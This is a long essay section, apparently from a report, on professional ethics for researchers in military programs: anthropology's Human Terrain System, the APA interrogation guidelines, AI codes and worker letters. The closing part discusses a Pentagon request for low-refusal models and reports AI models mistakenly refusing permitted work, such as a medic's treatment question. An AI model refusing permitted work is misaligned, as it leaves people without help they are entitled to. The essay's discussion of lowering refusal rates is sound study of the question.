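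In *Institutional Failure* (2016), Michael Davies dismissed the 2009 report as not credible, partly because some of its authors had discussed their own biases. Davies, who had studied the program at the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution, also thought that leading AAA members had made accusations without examining the teams' work. That objection is reasonable for some of the critics' articles, but it is weaker against a report that drew on dozens of insiders and had co-authors who, according to Time, worked closely with the military.

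People who joined the program gave a better reply. Bhatia complained that some academics had invented an enemy instead of finding out what the program did. David Matsuda, an anthropologist who served in Iraq, said he had come to save lives. Wintersteen agreed with critics that oversight was poor and that brigade staffs pressed anthropologists to hand over information about the people they studied. But he thought the AAA had made this worse, because its condemnation kept away the "highly motivated, ethical, critical anthropologists" who might have resisted that pressure.

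Wintersteen's argument is strongest if the program would have continued regardless of what anthropologists did, and it did continue for five years after the 2009 report. The argument also assumes that a conscientious member could protect informants from inside the program. The archive and the research manager's link to intelligence make that doubtful, because a member could act well in every interview and still have no control over the data afterward.

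#### Did anyone use the research to choose targets?

The program stated on its website that its role was "neither to directly assist in lethal targeting of insurgents" nor to collect intelligence for immediate action. But David Price told Time that the Army appeared to be using the program's information for targeting. As evidence, Time cited a remark by one of the program's anthropologists to the Dallas Morning News. She said she was not worried that her information might help soldiers kill or capture an insurgent, because people were already looking for "bad guys to kill" and she preferred that they not do it "in a vacuum".

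Her remark shows an attitude and how an interview could plausibly lead soldiers to a target, but it does not identify anyone they found that way. Davies wrote in E-International Relations in 2013 that some commanders had demanded help with targeting and that their teams had refused. He also acknowledged that a "tiny minority" of commanders valued cultural knowledge only because they thought it would improve their targeting.

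The public evidence includes demands for help with targeting, refusals, and commanders who wanted the data for targeting, but no documented case of a team's findings leading to a particular killing. That absence is weak reassurance because, according to Brian Price, who defends the program's value, the Army restricted almost all of the program's material to official use and classified much of it as Secret. A team could refuse to name a target while its earlier report on who influenced whom in the village stayed in the archive. If an intelligence officer used that report a year later, the team would probably never have heard about it.

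### Was it good research?

Some of the teams' work was plainly useful. Davies reports two cases from Afghanistan. One team member traced a network of irrigation workers on whom a district's economy depended, and persuaded the unit to stop interfering with the water. Another found that a base's purchases were driving up local prices so sharply that residents thought the soldiers were trying to starve them. Neither person was an expert on Afghanistan, but both had the time and training to look into something the soldiers had not thought to ask about.

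Such work seems to have been the exception. Teams often spent their time on basic census profiles of villages, which one commander compared to fighting a forest fire with a squirt gun. The software for preserving their findings did not connect properly to the Army's main systems. Turnover could reduce a good team to one person within months. Gusterson called the result "drive-by research", and Sims, who interviewed many former members, thought the quality of research possible in a war zone was open to interpretation.

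The conditions that troubled the AAA also affected the data. A farmer who is afraid to refuse an interview is probably also afraid to answer truthfully. He may tell armed visitors what he thinks they want to hear, or accuse a rival of helping the Taliban. Researchers in a peaceful village can return for a year and compare what people say with what they do, but a team that arrives with a patrol may have only an hour. The anthropologist Neil Whitehead added that the war, which the teams were part of, was changing the society they were trying to describe.

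Secrecy kept outside scholars from correcting the program's mistakes as they normally would. McFate and Fondacaro had hoped to share unclassified findings with universities. After 2010, a new director from the Army's intelligence staff brought the program closer to intelligence practice, and outside scholars could see even less of its work. An academic who draws a bad conclusion from twenty interviews can expect a rival to criticize it in print. The team's readers were busy officers who could judge whether a briefing was useful but usually couldn't tell whether it was right.

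Some officers objected to the whole approach. Ben Connable, a Marine major, argued in *All our eggs in a broken basket* (2009) that the program was undermining the military's own cultural competence. He wanted soldiers and marines to become the experts themselves through better training and intelligence work, and he feared that the expensive teams were taking attention and money from that slower work.

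### Did it work?

The fullest evaluation of the teams is *Human Terrain Teams* (2013), by Christopher Lamb, James Douglas Orton, Davies and Theodore Pikulsky at the National Defense University. They added their own interviews to commanders' assessments from three earlier studies, by West Point faculty (2008), the Center for Naval Analyses (2010) and the Institute for Defense Analyses (2011). According to Davies, a majority of commanders in each of the four sets valued their teams. Some wanted a team for every company, a unit of perhaps 150 soldiers.

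To find out why teams varied so much, Lamb and his co-authors also classed them as effective, partly effective or ineffective and compared how they had worked. Bad leaders, unqualified members and personal feuds ruined some teams. Others worked for commanders who cared only about killing insurgents and saw no use for what a social scientist could tell them. Effective teams had many of the same problems but kept them under control.

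The samples were modest. The Center for Naval Analyses interviewed 19 of the 71 commanders whom teams had supported. Lamb's group could not deal with the program directly, and it concentrated on teams in Afghanistan in the early years. Members rated their own teams more harshly than the commanders did, which would be surprising if they were simply promoting their work. The commanders may have been grateful for small improvements, or they may not have seen how thin some of the research was.

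One unhappy commander in Iraq told an Army investigator that he never looked at his team's products and that its surveys had made local people anxious. USA Today used this statement in 2013 to suggest that many commanders thought the teams worthless. Davies reasonably objected that the newspaper had quoted one commander against dozens. But the remark about anxious residents still deserves attention, because the evaluations that Davies describes drew on commanders and team members and did not ask Iraqis or Afghans about their experience of the surveys.

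USA Today also quoted the university study's bleaker finding that the teams "collectively were unable to make a major contribution to the counterinsurgency effort". Davies replied that the passage was mainly about the Army's failure to adopt counterinsurgency, and that the newspaper had left out the context. Both findings could easily be true, since a team might help one brigade avoid offending a tribe without much changing the war as a whole.

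#### Is there evidence of fewer deaths?

The best-known figure on the program's effect came from Colonel Martin Schweitzer, who commanded the brigade that received the first team. He told Congress in 2008 that the team had reduced his unit's combat operations by 60 to 70 percent within a year. Gates repeated the claim and the press reported it widely, but David Price disputed it.

Even if the count was right, it would show only that the brigade fought less often. Fighting in Afghanistan varies with the season, the district and the enemy's plans, and a new commander may change tactics for reasons unrelated to a five-person team. Schweitzer credited the team without a comparison that could separate its effect from these other causes. Early in the program, González wrote in *A Phoenix Rising* that no verifiable data showed that a team had saved a single life.

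The later studies did not fill this gap. According to Brian Price, all four were based on interviews, in which commanders said the teams had helped them use less force. He concedes that the benefits are hard to quantify. The commanders knew their areas well, so their agreement is some evidence that the teams prevented violence, but it cannot show how much violence they prevented or whether fewer people died as a result.

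For much of 2007 a few brigades had teams and most did not, so the Army could have compared attacks, raids and civilian deaths in similar districts with and without them. The result would have been rough, but much better than nothing. The request for a team in every brigade came after a single team had spent about two months in the field, and none of the evaluations that Davies and Brian Price describe made such a comparison. An alignment researcher who joins a military program because it might prevent deaths could ask, before the program expands, how anyone plans to measure them.

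### Why it closed

The Army ended the program on September 30, 2014, without announcing it. The public learned of the closure nine months later, when González reported it in CounterPunch. Some journalists attributed the decision to fraud, racism and sexual harassment, but Davies points out that most of the documented misconduct occurred before 2010. In 2010 the Army replaced Fondacaro with a serving colonel, Sharon Hamilton, who tightened hiring and payroll rules. Green reports that an Army audit in 2014 found the program well run.

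The Army said it closed the program because US combat in Afghanistan was ending and commanders no longer needed teams. This fits the dates, since the teams had also left Iraq when the troops did. Brian Price thinks budget cuts and years of criticism from anthropologists, journalists and some officers also played a part. The critics may well have made it harder for the Army to keep the program in peacetime, but there is little sign that their ethical arguments persuaded the people who closed it.

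*Good bye and good riddance to Human Terrain System*, a 2015 post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, said that history had vindicated the discipline's stand. It questioned how much credit the AAA deserved, suggesting that the association had acted only when a network of concerned members pushed it. The program ended along with the combat mission it served, so its closure does not settle who was right about the ethics.

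A small office in the United States called the Global Cultural Knowledge Network kept the research library and continued to answer soldiers' questions. In 2016 it had nine staff and a budget of about $1.2 million a year. Gary Phillips, an intelligence adviser in the Army command that had run the program, said his command should never again send social scientists to a battlefield because it lacked the administrative staff to manage them.

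## How did professional associations respond, and what could one do for AI researchers?

The AAA condemned the Army's Human Terrain System from outside. Two years earlier, the American Psychological Association (APA) had worked much more closely with the military. Its officials wrote ethics rules for psychologists who assist in interrogations and let Army psychologists decide much of what the rules said.

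### How the psychologists wrote their rules

In April 2004, news organizations published evidence that American soldiers had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. That November, The New York Times reported on a leaked Red Cross document about Guantánamo Bay, the US detention camp in Cuba. According to the document, psychologists there had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". Executives at the American Psychological Association (APA) wanted something to tell the press, and within days they were discussing a task force.

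Most of what outsiders know about that task force comes from an inquiry that the APA's board later commissioned from the law firm Sidley Austin. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) interviewed 148 people and read a large archive of emails for their *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*. They found that the APA's staff had first proposed ten members, four from the military or the Defense Department. The board set that list aside and asked for nominations. It received 111, about 70 percent of them for people without military or government jobs.

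When the selection committee met in March 2005, it had the nominations and one other outside document, a letter from Debra Dunivin, the Army psychologist who supported interrogations at Guantánamo. The committee picked six people who worked for the military or the Defense Department, five of whom Dunivin had named in her letter.

Morgan Banks was the senior psychologist of the Army's Special Operations Command. Larry James held Dunivin's post at Guantánamo before she did. The others were Navy psychologists Bryce Lefever and Michael Gelles (who had objected to abuse at Guantánamo), and Scott Shumate and Robert Fein from a Pentagon counterintelligence unit. Only three voting members came from outside: Jean Maria Arrigo, Nina Thomas and Michael Wessells. The chair had no vote, and Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, wrote almost everything she posted to the group's mailing list.

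Russ Newman, who ran the APA's most influential department, attended as an observer and argued for a simple public message over stricter rules. Several senior officials knew he was Dunivin's husband, but they neither disclosed it nor kept him out.

Arrigo began raising objections before the group met. She asked whether a professional association could enforce any ethical rule on people who work in secret, and she proposed inviting the American Medical Association's ethicist. Gerald Koocher, the APA's president-elect, attacked her questions on the mailing list, and the organizers ignored her proposal.

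The task force met for two and a half days in June 2005. By then, the Justice Department had defined torture so narrowly that a rule against it prohibited very little. Wessells, supported by Arrigo and Thomas, therefore wanted to use the definitions in the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect prisoners and civilians in war. The military members answered that they could not publicly oppose their own government, and Koocher called international law a distraction.

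Wessells then asked the group to say which techniques went too far, such as sleep deprivation or stress positions (painful postures prisoners must hold). Behnke's draft contained one limit, which barred psychologists from advising on techniques that cause psychological distress unless there was a legitimate purpose, such as preventing violence. Banks objected even to this and handwrote a replacement that prohibited nothing. Under the new wording, psychologists only had to be "mindful" that a prisoner might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

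Under the finished report's twelve guidelines, psychologists could advise on interrogations but could not take part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. They were to try to keep the methods "safe, legal, ethical, and effective", a phrase that Banks and Dunivin had already written into a draft of Army policy. The report stated more firmly that the APA's ethics code applied to interrogation work, which a CIA psychologist had disputed, and that nobody could both treat a prisoner and advise on that prisoner's interrogation.

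The three outsiders accepted the report, partly because Behnke promised a casebook of concrete examples, which Wessells remembers being due within four to six months. They also felt strong pressure from the military members and APA leaders in the room, who outnumbered them, and they later acknowledged that a formal dissent might have made a difference. Less than a week after the meeting, the APA's board declared an emergency and adopted the report as policy, a decision the association's Council of Representatives normally makes. Wessells resigned about six months later, when he learned that nobody had started on the casebook.

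Arrigo eventually made her objections public. According to Scientific American's *Keep Psychologists out of Interrogations at the Next Guantanamo*, an APA board member responded with an open letter to a radio host that attributed her views partly to a "troubled upbringing". Hoffman and colleagues say the remark was Koocher's. Arrigo had told the task force that her father took part in torture for the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA. She had also set up an archive of task force papers at the University of Colorado, which the investigators later used.

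### The inquiry's findings and the people who dispute them

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that Behnke and other APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to produce guidelines no stricter than the Department's own. By collusion they meant secret cooperation for an improper or dishonest purpose. They found that APA officials mainly wanted to win the Department's favor, but also wanted good publicity and room for the profession to grow. For three years after the meeting, Behnke regularly cleared the association's position on interrogations with Banks, and he worked with military psychologists to defeat stricter resolutions in the Council.

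The investigators found that APA officials had strong reasons to suspect that abusive interrogations were going on and chose not to ask. They did not find that anyone at the APA meant to support torture or knew for certain that the abuse was happening. Officials defended not asking by saying the information was classified. The investigators agreed that the full facts would have been extremely hard to get, but pointed out that these officials had contacts in the CIA and the Pentagon and never asked them.

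The APA accepted the findings. Susan McDaniel, a member of the committee that oversaw the inquiry, said in a statement that collusion had influenced the task force's creation, membership and report (Social Science Space, 2015). On August 7, 2015, the Council voted for a ban, under which psychologists "shall not conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" national security interrogations. *APA's Council Bans Psychologist Participation in National Security Interrogations* (American Psychological Association, 2015) gave the vote as 156 to 1, with seven abstentions, but a later letter to members (American Psychological Association, 2015) gave it as 157 to 1, with six. Larry James cast the only vote against, according to *Psychology Group Votes To Ban Members From Taking Part In Interrogations* (KPBS, 2015).

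The resolution also adopted the international definitions that Wessells had asked for ten years earlier. Just Security's *The APA's Watershed Move to Ban Psychologists' Complicity in Torture* explained that the resolution barred psychologists from working at Guantánamo and similar sites unless they worked for the detainees or an independent human rights body, or treated military personnel.

In response to the ban, the Pentagon sharply cut back psychologists' work with detainees at Guantánamo at the end of 2015. In January 2016 the Defense Department asked the APA to reconsider, in a letter that the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* lists among several replies to the inquiry. In August 2018 supporters of a change brought the Council a resolution that would have let military psychologists treat detainees. This could have helped detainees who need mental health care, since few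 civilian clinicians can reach them, but a prisoner has little reason to confide in a psychologist who works for the jailer. The Council blocked the resolution, and the British Psychological Society's *BPS reaffirms opposition to use of psychological methods for torture* (2018) welcomed the decision.

#### The replies and the lawsuit

People the inquiry criticized, and some colleagues, say it treated them unfairly. In an essay collected by the Society for Military Psychology, Richard Kilburg argued that the investigators had assigned motives to people and misrepresented what people said in interviews. In 2017 Banks, Behnke, Dunivin, James and Newman sued Hoffman and his law firm for defamation.

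The case is still at an early stage after nine years. The trial court dismissed the suit under a District of Columbia law that protects public debate from baseless lawsuits. On May 15, 2026, an appeals panel revived it, and the defendants asked the full court to review that ruling, according to the timeline in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023). The panel sent the case back so that both sides could collect evidence, and it did not decide that the inquiry was wrong.

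Much of the ruling concerns a March 2005 guidance document for military psychologists. The panel thought a juror could read the document as contradicting the inquiry, according to a brief supporting the defendants by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026). The committee objects that an honest reading of an ambiguous document is not defamation, even if the reading is mistaken.

If the military's rules already prohibited abuse, APA guidelines that copied them did less harm than the inquiry implied. But Banks told the investigators ten years later that some stress positions might be acceptable, and he still would not list sleep deprivation as always forbidden. Other findings, including those about the selection of members, Newman's marriage and Behnke's authorship of the chair's messages, don't depend on what the guidance meant.

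### Why an association might write its employer's rules

The investigators called Behnke, a lawyer and psychologist, brilliant and charming, and most of the people around him were respected professionals. Another association could easily repeat the steps that led them to weak rules.

Psychology depended on the Defense Department, which employed many psychologists, paid for research and had run a trial in which psychologists learned to prescribe psychiatric drugs, something psychiatrists otherwise controlled. In 2005 the department was also deciding how psychologists and psychiatrists would support interrogations. APA officials worried that psychiatrists would get the leading role, so a strict ethics code could have meant fewer jobs and less influence for their members. When two professions compete for the same employer, each can gain by being more accommodating than the other.

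Those doing the work were the ones who understood it. An association that wants informed rules has to consult such people, but they have careers to protect and may be under orders. One of the military members said he could not take a public stand against the government.

Vague wording suited almost everyone at the time, because the APA could tell reporters that it had banned torture while the military kept every technique that its own lawyers did not call torture. Much of this latitude came from the word "legal", because the administration decided what the law meant. OpenAI's "all lawful purposes" contract similarly depends on how the government's lawyers interpret the law.

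Nobody inside the APA had much reason to resist. Its leaders had decided in the 1990s that the association was too hard on its members, and they hired Behnke to run a gentler program of education and advice. The investigators found little sign that anyone discussed which position was ethically right.

The AAA's experience suggests that an association need not keep military employees off its ethics committees. Its 2007 commission included insiders and still produced most of the case against the Human Terrain System. Insiders were a minority on that commission, however, whereas they held six of the nine votes on the APA's task force. The AAA commission also had about a year and a half to work. Its members published monthly columns inviting comment, and they admitted in their report that they still disagreed about transparency. The APA's task force had one long weekend, and its sponsors knew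 beforehand what they wanted it to say.

### What the associations' tools achieved

A professional code helps most when it names a specific act. The 2005 guidelines required psychologists to be ethical but changed little. The 2015 resolution barred them from the interrogation room, so a commander could see at once whether a psychologist had obeyed it. But specific rules also prohibit some harmless acts, such as sitting in on an interrogation purely to protect the prisoner.

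The AAA's rules on secrecy show how hard it is to choose which act to forbid. In 2007 Peacock and colleagues recommended that the association consider restoring its 1971 ban on secret research and add language on settings where people cannot freely consent.

In 2009 the AAA strengthened its language against secret research, as Ellison and Wellner (2013) recount in *Social Scientists and the Human Terrain System (HTS) Project*. The AAA did not restore the 1971 ban, but it told anthropologists not to withhold results from the people they had studied if they shared those results with others. It allowed restrictions that protect those people. An anthropologist could therefore withhold a village's secrets from an army, but could not give the army a report that the villagers were not allowed to see.

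The 2012 revision called compartmented research ethically problematic, because researchers who do not know a project's full purpose cannot explain it to participants or get their informed consent. That reasoning applies to an alignment researcher who trains a model without knowing what the customer will do with it, although there may be no research participants to inform.

**Public censure.** An association can easily issue a statement to tell members, employers and the public where the profession stands. The AAA's 2007 statement on the Human Terrain System probably discouraged some anthropologists from joining, but the Army continued the program for seven more years. Associations can also censure the wrong person, as the AAA did when it condemned Franz Boas for exposing spies. Many associations stay silent. Ellison and Wellner found no significant debate about the program in the American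 Political Science Association or the APA.

**Vetting job advertisements.** The AAA set up its commission partly because it was unsure whether to print advertisements from intelligence agencies in its newsletter. Peacock and colleagues proposed a warning on every job, grant and fellowship notice, telling readers to consult the ethics code first. A committee of three would quickly review military and intelligence notices, and could either print them with advice attached or withhold the text and give only contact details. Members would still learn that the job existed, and nobody would have to decide in general whether military work is acceptable.

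In 1991 the APA had taken a blunter step, refusing all military advertising because the armed forces excluded gay men and lesbians. Hoffman and colleagues report that the ban disappointed many military psychologists and that the APA lifted it in 2004, while the exclusion was still in force. By the time of the task force, APA officials were working to improve relations with the Department. An advertising ban loses the association money and goodwill, so its leaders will be tempted to drop it.

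**Confidential counseling.** Peacock and colleagues also wanted a group of experienced anthropologists, some of whom had worked with these institutions, to advise members who were considering a job there or had run into trouble in one. They warned against demonizing colleagues who chose such careers. People who expect contempt from their profession are unlikely to ask it for help. Early advice may also prevent a bad decision, whereas a complaint can only lead to punishment afterward.

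Counseling has the opposite weakness to censure, because outsiders cannot tell whether it works. It can also end up serving the employer. A psychologist at Guantánamo asked Behnke in confidence whether to push for access to detainees' medical records. Behnke strongly advised against it. This was good advice, but he gave it partly because it would look terrible if the press found out. He had two clients, since he also helped to train interrogation psychologists under a Defense Department contract.

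**Complaints.** The APA could investigate its members and told the public that it would, but its ethics office only read documents the two sides sent and interviewed nobody. It kept a complaint against John Leso, an Army psychologist at Guantánamo, in preliminary inquiry for six years, then closed it. In an internal memo, an official argued that sleep deprivation and isolation might not be unethical in every case. The APA presented its rules to journalists as strict but treated them as vague when it had to apply them. The AAA had stopped judging complaints in the 1990s, which at least made clear to members that the code depended on their own consciences.

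**Expulsion and loss of license.** Expulsion deters only people who want to remain members. James Mitchell, a psychologist who helped design the CIA's harsh interrogations, resigned from the American Psychological Association (APA) while a complaint against him was pending. The APA office handling the complaint had found three members with that name but had not checked whether any of them was the man in the news.

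A license is different, because most clinical psychologists cannot practice without one. A state board can take it away, and many boards draw on the APA's ethics code. This probably helps explain why the Pentagon paid attention to the 2015 ban. Even so, the board that received the complaint about Leso took no action. A board can penalize someone only if it is willing to act and can get the evidence, which the government may be keeping secret.

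### What computing's codes require

AI researchers have several professional associations but do not need a license to practice. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. Members must avoid harm, assess the risks of their systems thoroughly, and report signs of danger. Under the code, they may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. The code does not rule out weapons, but those responsible for a system meant to do harm must make sure that the harm is ethically justified and as small as possible.

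Engineers in the IEEE, a worldwide society for electrical engineering and related fields, promise to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, to disclose conflicts of interest, and to promptly reveal anything that might endanger the public. The IEEE's code of ethics has no guidance for cases where the danger is classified and revealing it would be a crime.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's own society, adapted its code from the ACM's. The large conferences have more influence in practice because researchers need to publish at them. NeurIPS, one of the biggest, began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their work and later turned this into a checklist. Reviewers can refer troubling papers to ethics reviewers. The conference's code of ethics also excludes research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, a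 much more definite rule than any in the ACM's code.

But a conference can judge only the papers it receives. A researcher who tunes a targeting model on a classified network won't send that work to NeurIPS, so a rule about submissions doesn't affect it. The researcher could still publish unrelated work there every year.

The ACM and the IEEE can expel a member for breaking their codes. Expulsion would embarrass someone with a public reputation but not stop them from working, because AI labs and governments do not require membership. The closest thing to a license in this work is a security clearance, which the government issues. A researcher may lose that clearance for reporting a danger in the wrong way, but risks no penalty from any professional body for ignoring the danger.

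### Letters and unions

AI researchers have no professional association with real power, so they have mostly relied on letters to their employers. The best-known case began in 2017, when Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai arguing that Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

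That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In a few months, the employees had achieved more than the AAA's statement did against the Human Terrain System. Google needed them and competitors were eager to hire them, an advantage that anthropologists lacked.

The victory was also limited. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and that July it received one of the Pentagon's prototype AI contracts. No contract or outside body had bound the company to its principles, so it could change them when its business or its leaders' views changed.

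Employees of AI companies wrote letters about military use again in 2026. The letters did not stop the trend, which continued with the Department's classified-network agreements in May. A company that refuses the work can expect others to take it, and a letter to one employer can do little about that.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several leading AI companies addressed this problem of competition in a different area, the automation of AI research. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow that automation. The statement had 1,134 signatures at its launch on July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171.

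The statement's signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so it was not a protest by staff against management. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The statement does not commit any company to anything or mention military use. The range of signers shows that AI researchers at competing firms can organize within weeks. But the researchers who might resist an employer's demands signed alongside company leaders, and the government they appealed to is also the customer for military work.

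Letters have a more basic drawback for researchers inside a secret program, who can object only to what they are allowed to know and say. Once the campaign is over, no one is left to advise a researcher who needs help six months later.

Unions are a lasting form of organization. Google employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, and in 2025 about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London reportedly sought to join a British union, partly because of the company's military ties. A union can provide lawyers, pay striking members and help employees the company has punished for speaking up. It has less power over the company's choice of customers. US employers must bargain with a recognized union over pay and conditions, but generally not over what to build or whom to sell it to, and Google never recognized the Alphabet union as a bargaining partner.

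### What an AI association could offer

Confidential advice would be the most useful service to offer first. It requires no license or power to punish, and several of the researchers now entering classified work could use it. The advisers should include people who have held clearances and know which questions a person may discuss outside the program. They should also disclose who pays them. An adviser who trains staff for the Department of War, as Behnke did, might still give good advice, but researchers should know about that work before they call.

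Conferences and job boards could copy the AAA commission's plan for advertisements. A notice for a post in a military program might include facts such as whether the researcher may publish, who can overrule a safety finding, and whether the job requires compartmented work. Employers might refuse to supply these facts, but the refusal would itself be useful information. The Department would still find recruits, but fewer of them would be surprised by the conditions.

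A code would be harder to write well. A committee of cleared lab employees might produce a rule that members should help to make military AI "safe, lawful and reliable", which is so vague that hardly anyone could object to it or break it. A rule that forbids members to sign an evaluation after someone has removed an unfavorable result would be much more useful, because a researcher could quote it to a manager and both would know what it meant. To get rules like that, an association would need three things that Wessells and Arrigo lacked: a committee on which military and lab employees were a minority, enough time for members to comment, and a right to publish dissents.

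Money may be the largest obstacle. AI companies sponsor the field's conferences and employ many of its leading researchers, and some now sell to the Department. An AI association would probably depend on these companies more than the APA depended on the military. Funding it through members' dues would make it more independent but leave it with a smaller budget, and the lawsuit over the Hoffman report suggests that an association that investigates powerful people should expect years of legal bills.

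One can reasonably argue for having no code until someone can do it properly. Banks came to the 2005 meeting wanting the APA to approve work that military psychologists were already doing, and it did. Without the task force, the psychologists would have had to defend that work without their profession's endorsement. A lab or ministry could likewise cite a weak AI code as approval whenever someone asked about safety. Advice and honest job notices carry much less of this risk because an employer cannot easily present them as approval.

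## To whom does a researcher inside a program owe loyalty?

One of the military psychologists who worked on the APA's 2005 interrogation rules said he could not take a public stand against his own government. Medical ethicists call this kind of conflict dual loyalty, in which a professional has duties both to an employer or state and to the people the work affects. Military doctors have argued about it for generations, and their profession has the clearest rules for it.

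In 1956, the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted regulations stating that medical ethics are the same in war as in peace. A later version adds that doctors with conflicting loyalties owe their first duty to their patients. Suppose an army surgeon has one free operating table, a lightly wounded sergeant whom the commander wants back in action, and an enemy prisoner who is bleeding to death. Under the First Geneva Convention, only medical urgency can determine who is treated first, so the surgeon operates on the prisoner.

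In the early 2000s, Physicians for Human Rights and the University of Cape Town drew up guidelines that put a military health worker's duties as a health professional above their duties as an officer. The guidelines allow the state's interests to come before the patient's only in exceptional cases that a competent professional authority has defined, which keeps commanders and doctors from inventing exceptions under pressure.

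Defenders of military authority reply that a doctor in uniform also serves a lawful chain of command. Soldiers give up some freedoms that civilian patients have and depend on a medical service that supports the mission. Michael Gross argued in *Bioethics and Armed Conflict* (2006) that war changes medical ethics, because a state fighting for survival may have claims that outweigh one patient's welfare. A commander who answers to elected civilians also has a better right than a doctor to decide the mission. But this argument covers only lawful orders, and it works poorly when the order is to harm the patient.

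In 2014 a Navy nurse at Guantánamo refused to continue force-feeding detainees on hunger strike, a practice that the World Medical Association condemns. The nurse's commander sought to have the nurse discharged, the American Nurses Association supported the nurse, and the Navy dropped the matter the following year. Unlike the nurse, an alignment researcher who objects to an assignment has no identifiable patient, no written professional rule and no national association to call on.

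### Whom an alignment researcher might serve

The employer has the most obvious claim to a researcher's loyalty. It pays the researcher, who has promised to protect its secrets and do the assigned work. But a company also wants to keep its customer, and a researcher who treats keeping the customer as a professional duty will find it hard to report an expensive fault.

An elected government has a stronger claim to a researcher's loyalty than a company does, because voters can remove it and courts can restrain it. But that claim belongs to the government as a whole, including its laws, judges and legislature, so an official who asks for something illegal isn't speaking for the government in that sense.

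Users are the soldiers and analysts who rely on the system. They resemble a doctor's patients in that a hidden fault may get them killed, but they are also the people most likely to misuse the system.

The people the system is used on may have the most to lose. Many are foreigners who can't vote in the country that runs the program, and they may never learn that a model had any part in what happened to them.

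The research field needs honest results, and the work of a few researchers can lead colleagues abroad to distrust the rest, as happened to social scientists after Project Camelot. The public wants protection from foreign attack and also from its own government's surveillance, so both sides in almost any dispute can claim to act for the public. Loyalty to the public is therefore a poor guide in a particular case.

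Anthropologists had a simpler answer in 1971, when the American Anthropological Association made the people they studied their paramount responsibility. For an alignment researcher, the closest equivalent would be the people the system is used on, but their interests conflict. For example, if a model flags vehicles that may be carrying bombs, lowering the threshold for a warning may lead soldiers to shoot more innocent drivers, while raising it may let more bombs reach a market.

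Some of the people affected are also enemy fighters, whom the law of war allows soldiers to attack. A doctor can put a wounded enemy first because the doctor's job is to treat him, but a researcher who put him first while he was still fighting could not do the research job.

The researcher still has two duties to the people a system is used on, whoever they are: not to leave in place errors that could injure them, and not to help anyone harm them unlawfully. The duty to be honest about what the system does extends even further, because a company, a general, a court and a voter all need accurate findings to make their own decisions. So it seems reasonable to put honesty and the refusal to help with plainly unlawful harm above any instruction. Within those limits, the employer and the government can decide, and the researcher can argue with them openly.

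### A request for fewer refusals

A real request makes that ranking easier to judge. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that Pentagon contract papers called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase was in a document labeled P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper on February 6, 2026, which indicated that the company had agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

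OpenAI said the Department had proposed the wording in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also said the document was a draft. But the outlet had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the outlet contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Department needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon aide suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing".

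The papers therefore show that somebody at the Department wanted such a model, but they don't establish that OpenAI promised one. The request is likely to recur anyway. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Department had begun to deploy "military-tuned" versions of leading models. Someone has to decide what such a model will decline.

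A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, usually in a test. Developers can lower it by training the model on examples in which it should have helped, or by loosening a separate filter. The rate alone doesn't show whether the refusals were right. Suppose a model declines 500 of 10,000 realistic requests, or 5 percent. Reviewers judge that 440 of those refusals are mistakes, 40 stop something plainly illegal, and 20 are disputed. A researcher who fixes only the mistakes brings the rate down to 0.6 percent. If a customer insists on 0.1 percent, or 10 refusals, the model must also comply with at least 50 of the remaining 60 requests. A researcher told to lower refusals should therefore start by reading the refused requests and sorting them.

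#### When the refusal is a plain error

An AI model might refuse to tell a combat medic how to treat nerve agent poisoning because the question resembles one about making the poison. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence.

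A researcher should fix mistaken refusals like these promptly. The employer, the government and the user all benefit, and nobody outside the program gains when a medic goes without an answer. The researcher should then rerun the tests for dangerous requests, since training that removes mistaken refusals can also weaken correct refusals of similar requests. A researcher who dislikes making a military more effective has a reason to turn down the post, but that doesn't justify leaving faults in a tool that other people rely on.

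#### When the refusal prevents unlawful use

Suppose an official without legal authority asks the model to compile files on everyone who attended a protest. A contract for "all lawful purposes", such as the one OpenAI signed, doesn't entitle the customer to this, and the chain of command doesn't oblige anyone to carry out an unlawful order. The researcher should keep the safeguard against such requests. If a manager wants it removed, the researcher can ask for the instruction and its legal basis in writing, and refuse if the answer is plainly inadequate. Taking the matter further is harder when the facts are classified.

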